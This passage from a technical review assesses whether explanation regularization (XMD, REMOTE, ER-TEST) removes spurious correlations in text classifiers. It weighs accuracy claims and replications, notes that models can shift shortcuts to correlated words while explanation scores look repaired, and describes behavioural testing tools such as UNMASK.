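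According to the paper's abstract, XMD can improve out-of-distribution performance on text classification by up to 18%. The largest gain in either table is on Movies, where accuracy rises from 82.0 to 94.5. This is an increase of 12.5 percentage points, or about 15% of the starting accuracy. The largest gain for hate speech is 3.4 points, or about 5% in relative terms.

The October 2022 preprint by Lee and colleagues contains the same two tables and the 18% claim, so the number is not left over from different results in that version. Lee and colleagues repeated the claim in the abstract for their demonstration at the ACL conference in Toronto in July 2023. The instructions published with the code do not include it.

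The 18% could still come from the paper's simulation of how accuracy changes with annotation time, which reports accuracies only in a graph. The models in that simulation learned from different amounts of feedback, so one of them could have gained more than the models in the tables. But the paper does not connect the 18% to any particular comparison, and the tables support a maximum of about 15%, on one dataset with an unstable baseline.

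### How long the clicks take

Real people took part only in a timing test. Two graduate students annotated 50 instances using XMD's instance explanations and ordinary rationale labelling, and no sentence appeared under both methods. In ordinary labelling, the annotator marks important words without seeing a model's scores. Annotating a sentence took about 60 seconds with XMD and 110 seconds with ordinary labelling. The time for ordinary labelling is close to the 110.31 seconds that Joshi and colleagues measured for crowd workers marking rationales.

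At these speeds, two people working for an hour could annotate about 120 sentences with XMD, compared with 65 by ordinary labelling. Lee and colleagues used the two averages to simulate larger and smaller time budgets. Both kinds of annotation worked better than none, and XMD was most useful when the budget was under an hour, particularly on the outside datasets.

The test doesn't show that the faster feedback was equally good. Annotators may have saved some of the time by accepting scores that looked reasonable, and the paper doesn't report how well the students' clicks matched careful rationales. Unlike REMOTE's experiments, the test also doesn't show whether an hour spent on explanations is more useful than an hour spent labelling new sentences.

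SST has about 6,900 training sentences. If the sentiment experiment used rationales for all of them, one person working at sixty seconds per sentence would need roughly 115 hours to provide the same feedback through instance explanations. Task explanations should be far quicker, since one click covers every sentence with the word, but nobody timed them. The paper also didn't test its claim that the interface is easy for non-experts.

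### Code and demonstration

The code that Lee and colleagues released was still public on GitHub in February 2026. To run it, a user has to set up a PostgreSQL database, a web server and the interface on a Linux machine. The instructions are for Python 3.8 and include a warning that the listed package versions may not suit the user's system. In them, the user creates a software environment called "xmd" but then activates one called "hilt-demo", so a newcomer should expect to correct some of the setup steps.

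In July 2026, the project page of Lee and colleagues showed an overview and pictures but no link to a live demonstration. The ACL's online archive lists a recorded video alongside their paper. Anyone who wants to try the clicking will probably have to install XMD first.

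## Whether changing the explanations removes the spurious correlation

Correcting a model through its explanations works only if someone recognises the spurious pattern in the scores, the scores reflect what the model uses, and lowering a score changes how the model behaves. Otherwise, retraining can make the heat-map look better without fixing the model's mistakes. REMOTE's fairness results support the link between scores and behaviour, though unevenly. XMD used simulated feedback, so it did not test whether people can recognise spurious patterns.

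### False alarms on newspaper articles

The most direct test of behaviour predates both REMOTE and XMD. Kennedy, Ren and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty that pushed the sampling-and-occlusion scores of group identifiers toward zero. For Gab, they penalised 25 words, including "muslim", "gay" and "women", chosen from those a simpler classifier weighted most heavily. They used ten for Stormfront. They then ran the models on the *New York Times* articles, where every "hate" label counts as a false alarm.

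In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiment, largely using the original code. The table shows the percentage of articles that the models correctly labelled as harmless, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Training data | Study | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | Original | 77.8 ± 4.8 | 83.2 ± 5.0 |
| Gab | Replication | 70.5 ± 4.7 | 74.6 ± 5.7 |
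| Stormfront | Original | 92.3 ± 4.1 | 95.4 ± 2.0 |
| Stormfront | Replication | 91.9 ± 2.6 | 90.9 ± 2.8 |

For Gab, both studies found a gain of four or five points, which is about as large as the spread between runs. The original figures are averages over ten runs, so the gain is roughly 2.5 times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. The replication is harder to judge because Purohit and colleagues mention ten runs in one place but write elsewhere that they lacked the time to run the method several times. For Stormfront, the original study found a gain of three points, but the replication found a loss of one. Purohit and colleagues still list the Stormfront improvement among the claims they reproduced, which fits their F1 scores (56.5 without the penalty, 56.9 with it) but not their results on the news articles.

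In the original result for Gab, recall rose slightly, from 66.8 to 69.0, so labelling less text as hate doesn't explain the drop in false alarms. A penalty ten times stronger raised accuracy on the articles to 90.1 and lowered F1 on Gab from 67.9 to 66.7. Deleting the 25 words from all the text gave almost the same accuracy on the articles, 89.8, but lowered F1 on Gab to 63.4. The stronger penalty therefore beat deletion by about three points of F1, presumably because the model could still use an identifier together with its context.

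The articles contain the words that the penalty targeted, so they are a good test of whether the correction worked for those words, but a poor test of whether the model learned another shortcut.

### Gains on other datasets

Joshi and colleagues, also from Ren's group, designed *ER-TEST* to evaluate models more widely, with three kinds of out-of-distribution test. The first uses unseen datasets from other sources. The second uses contrast sets, which are real test sentences that people have edited to change their meaning. A model gets credit only if it labels the original and all its edited versions correctly. The third uses functional tests, which check one ability at a time with artificial sentences, such as handling negation or ignoring typing errors.

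The next table gives results for sentiment, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations. The instance-level feedback was rationales for individual film-review sentences, and the task-level feedback came from two published lists of positive and negative words. Both used the absolute penalty and a gradient-based score that takes less computation than integrated gradients.

| Test | No feedback | Instance-level | Task-level |
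|---|---|---|---|
| SST (in-distribution) | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 94.5 ± 0.6 |
| Amazon | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 92.0 ± 0.5 |
| Yelp | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 94.1 ± 0.9 |
| Movies | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 95.8 ± 1.0 |
| IMDb contrast sets | 73.9 ± 4.6 | 81.5 ± 1.9 | 83.5 ± 0.5 |

Feedback made almost no difference on in-distribution data but helped on every out-of-distribution test. Results were similar for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the squared penalty raised F1 on an unseen dataset from 46.2 to 54.2, but no setting improved significantly on the original dataset. Word lists did less well on the functional tests, where only one task-level setting had a lower average failure rate than the model without feedback.

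These gains are evidence that explanation regularization can help a model generalise, but weaker evidence that it removes spurious correlations, because the feedback marked which words should count and did not target any known shortcut. The effect also depended oddly on the amount of feedback. With rationales for a random 15% of the training sentences, accuracy on Movies averaged 86.2, lower than with no feedback.

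Joshi and colleagues also found that half an hour of marking rationales helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling new sentences. That comparison depends on slow labelling, since their crowd workers took 141 seconds per label and so produced only 615 in 24 hours. At the 12 seconds per post that REMOTE's annotators needed, 615 labels would take about two hours.

The results were mostly unfavourable on hate speech. Joshi and colleagues trained models on Stormfront and marked group identifiers as unimportant. Four of the five penalties they tried, including both used in XMD, raised the FPRD on Stormfront, HatEval and Gab. On Stormfront, it rose from 1.11 to 2.18 with the squared penalty and to 1.39 with the absolute one. The fifth penalty, which requires only that important words score higher than unimportant ones, lowered the FPRD to 0.56 and raised accuracy on Gab from 89.4% to 92.8%.

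In REMOTE, by contrast, regularization alone lowered the FPRD every time. The results may differ because Joshi and colleagues marked every word except the identifiers as important, so the stricter penalties pushed even words like "the" toward high scores. Kennedy and colleagues penalised only the identifiers.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) independently repeated the sentiment experiment in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, using the same model but 15 runs per setting instead of three. With the same type of score and penalty as in the table above, average F1 on Movies went from 91.0 to 91.1, whereas Joshi and colleagues had seen accuracy rise by almost six points. Penalising the model's attention, its internal weights on the words, brought F1 to 93.1. Much of the average improvement came from fewer runs generalising badly. With only three runs, one bad baseline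 run can greatly exaggerate the method's benefit.

### How the shortcut can survive a low score

A penalty on one word doesn't change the training labels, so the model can still fit them using any other word that carries the same information. Suppose a simple classifier adds up a weight for each word and predicts hate when the total is above 1. In its training data, "muslims" and "mosque" nearly always occur together, in hateful posts. A weight of 2 on "muslims" and 0 on "mosque" fits those posts, but so does the reverse. If a person marks "muslims" as irrelevant, swapping the two weights removes the penalty without reducing training accuracy.

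| Harmless sentence | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Many muslims live here | 2 (hate) | 0 (not hate) |
| The mosque has a new roof | 0 (not hate) | 2 (hate) |
| Many muslims pray at the mosque | 2 (hate) | 2 (hate) |

A heat-map would show no reliance on "muslims", and a test on sentences like the first would suggest a complete repair.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) observed this kind of substitution in image classifiers that base their predictions on named concepts. One classifier was supposed to tell water birds from land birds, but in the training photographs the background usually matched the bird. After background concepts such as "lake" and "forest" were removed, ordinary retraining led the classifier to use "water" and "bamboo" instead.

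Their remedy changes the training data. Six people marked the concepts they considered spurious, and a program then gave more weight to images in which those concepts did not match the usual label. It also altered some of the other images to weaken the link between concept and label. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, such as water birds photographed on land, rose from 71.9% to 79.4% for one type of model and from 25.8% to 51.9% for another, although the second result varied by 16 points between sessions. An earlier method, which is closer to explanation regularization, penalises the model for responding to marked image patches, and the first model scored 71.6% with it. People only had to mark the concepts, and when a language model marked them instead for the second type of model, the result was no worse, at 58.3%.

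For text, the word rankings that Kennedy and colleagues published from before and after their penalty are mixed evidence. "Mosques" and "muhammad" fell by 260 and 635 places even though they were not on the penalised list, whereas substitution would have made them rise. "Traitor" and "poisoned" rose, which is reasonable for hate speech. But "stayed" rose 5,606 places and "alive" 1,013, so both are now among the 20 most important words despite having no obvious connection to hate. The rankings use the same scoring method that the penalty used in training, so they might not show reliance that the method doesn't measure.

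Ferreira and colleagues tested this by penalising attention in the network's last layer and then scoring the words with five other methods. Agreement between the attention scores and human rationales rose from 35.6 to 78.6 on a scale of 100. Among the other methods, the largest change was from 59.0 to 64.5, and three changed by 0.1 points or less. Attention improved only in the last layer, so the model apparently kept using much the same words in its earlier layers.

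REMOTE and XMD use scores that depend on the whole network, which makes this kind of evasion harder. However, Ferreira and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty barely changed the gradient-based explanations, raising agreement only from 50.7 to 53.8. When they forced agreement up to 81.5, F1 on Movies dropped from 91.0 to 75.8, with a standard deviation of 15.1. They conclude that greater reliance on the human-marked words probably does not cause the improvement on outside data.

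That conclusion applies most clearly to sentiment rationales. Requiring a model to ignore a few group identifiers constrains it much less than requiring it to match a person's choice of words in every sentence, and may do less harm. Some methods also tie the scores more closely to the model's behaviour. In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) train a separate component to select important words, with a penalty if removing those words hardly affects the prediction. They report better accuracy both in and out of distribution.

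A gain might come from the extra training signal rather than from better reasoning. In *Regularization through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to rate conversations, with or without written explanations of the ratings. Explanations helped in all 18 combinations of dataset and task, but some explanations made of random words from a similar vocabulary also helped. Their method differs from explanation regularization because the model learns to write the explanations. Still, the result suggests a useful control for XMD, which is to penalise randomly chosen words and measure how much of the improvement remains.

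### Patterns that nobody thinks to look for

Spurious correlations with group identifiers are easy to recognize. Dixon and colleagues had measured the problem before REMOTE or XMD existed, and anyone who sees "muslims" at the top of a list of hate-speech words can tell that something is wrong. Spurious correlations with punctuation marks, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe in newsgroup posts, are harder to recognize. A heat-map would highlight the marks, but a person looking for meaningful words could easily dismiss a highlighted comma as noise.

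Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this difficulty in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted spurious signals in image datasets and trained models that relied on them. The explanation methods they tried were ineffective when the user didn't know which signal to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some of these methods are closely related to word-scoring methods, and they sometimes indicated a spurious signal that the model did not use, which would lead a user to correct a fault the model didn't have.

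Some spurious patterns don't depend on a particular word that a user could click on. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) showed that large language models can associate a sentence structure with a topic. A model answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

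To study the effect under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of openly available models, on data in which each subject had its own sentence structure. The models scored 0.90 to 0.94 on familiar combinations of subject and structure, even when an antonym replaced an important word. Scores fell by 0.37 to 0.54 when the structure came from another subject. The models scored only 0.13 to 0.24 on the complete nonsense questions, which were much less effective than the Paris example suggests.

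The training data in that experiment were designed to create the problem, but a released OLMo-2 model had a similar one. On a tweet sentiment task, its score fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the wording followed a template from another domain. To find this, the researchers had to suspect sentence structure, write the first templates and check the versions that a language model produced from them. XMD's ranking of words would not have pointed them to sentence structure.

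### Testing behaviour directly

A developer can check a correction without trusting the scores by removing the suspected pattern from a sentence and seeing whether the prediction changes. In the mosque example, replacing "mosque" with "library" would expose the new shortcut. Contrast sets rely on such edits, but writing them by hand is slow, and someone has to think of testing "mosque".

*UNMASK*, from August 2026, automates much of this. After a language model proposes its executable tests, a statistical check keeps the patterns that reliably predict a label. Another language model then rewrites sentences to remove a pattern without changing the meaning. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, a separate model checks the meaning, and the classifier runs on both versions. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label drops consistently, the pattern probably affects its predictions.

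The process found ten candidate patterns in a dataset of sentence pairs. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. One pattern that neither model used was strongly associated with a label in the data, with an odds ratio of 10, so a person who looked only at the data would have wanted to correct it.

The same tests then sort the training examples into groups for retraining. One retraining method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, on HANS, a test set designed so that shortcuts based on word overlap fail. Another raised the lowest accuracy for any group of online comments from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier method, which needed people to label which groups the comments mentioned, reached 70.1%.

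The study needed people mainly to set up the process and audit 100 of the edited sentences, 94 of which kept the correct label. Nobody had to recognise a pattern in a heat-map. But the process can find only patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes many that depend on meaning or style. An edit can also change more than the intended pattern, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what that pattern contributes. In the online comments, the process missed "male" and "female", two of the eight group identities that the dataset labels.

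Behavioural tests also have to cover both kinds of error. With one retraining method in *UNMASK*, using the discovered patterns instead of a simple list of suspicious words made BERT more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, but less accurate on toxic ones. A test containing only harmless sentences, like the *New York Times* articles, would have shown only the improvement.
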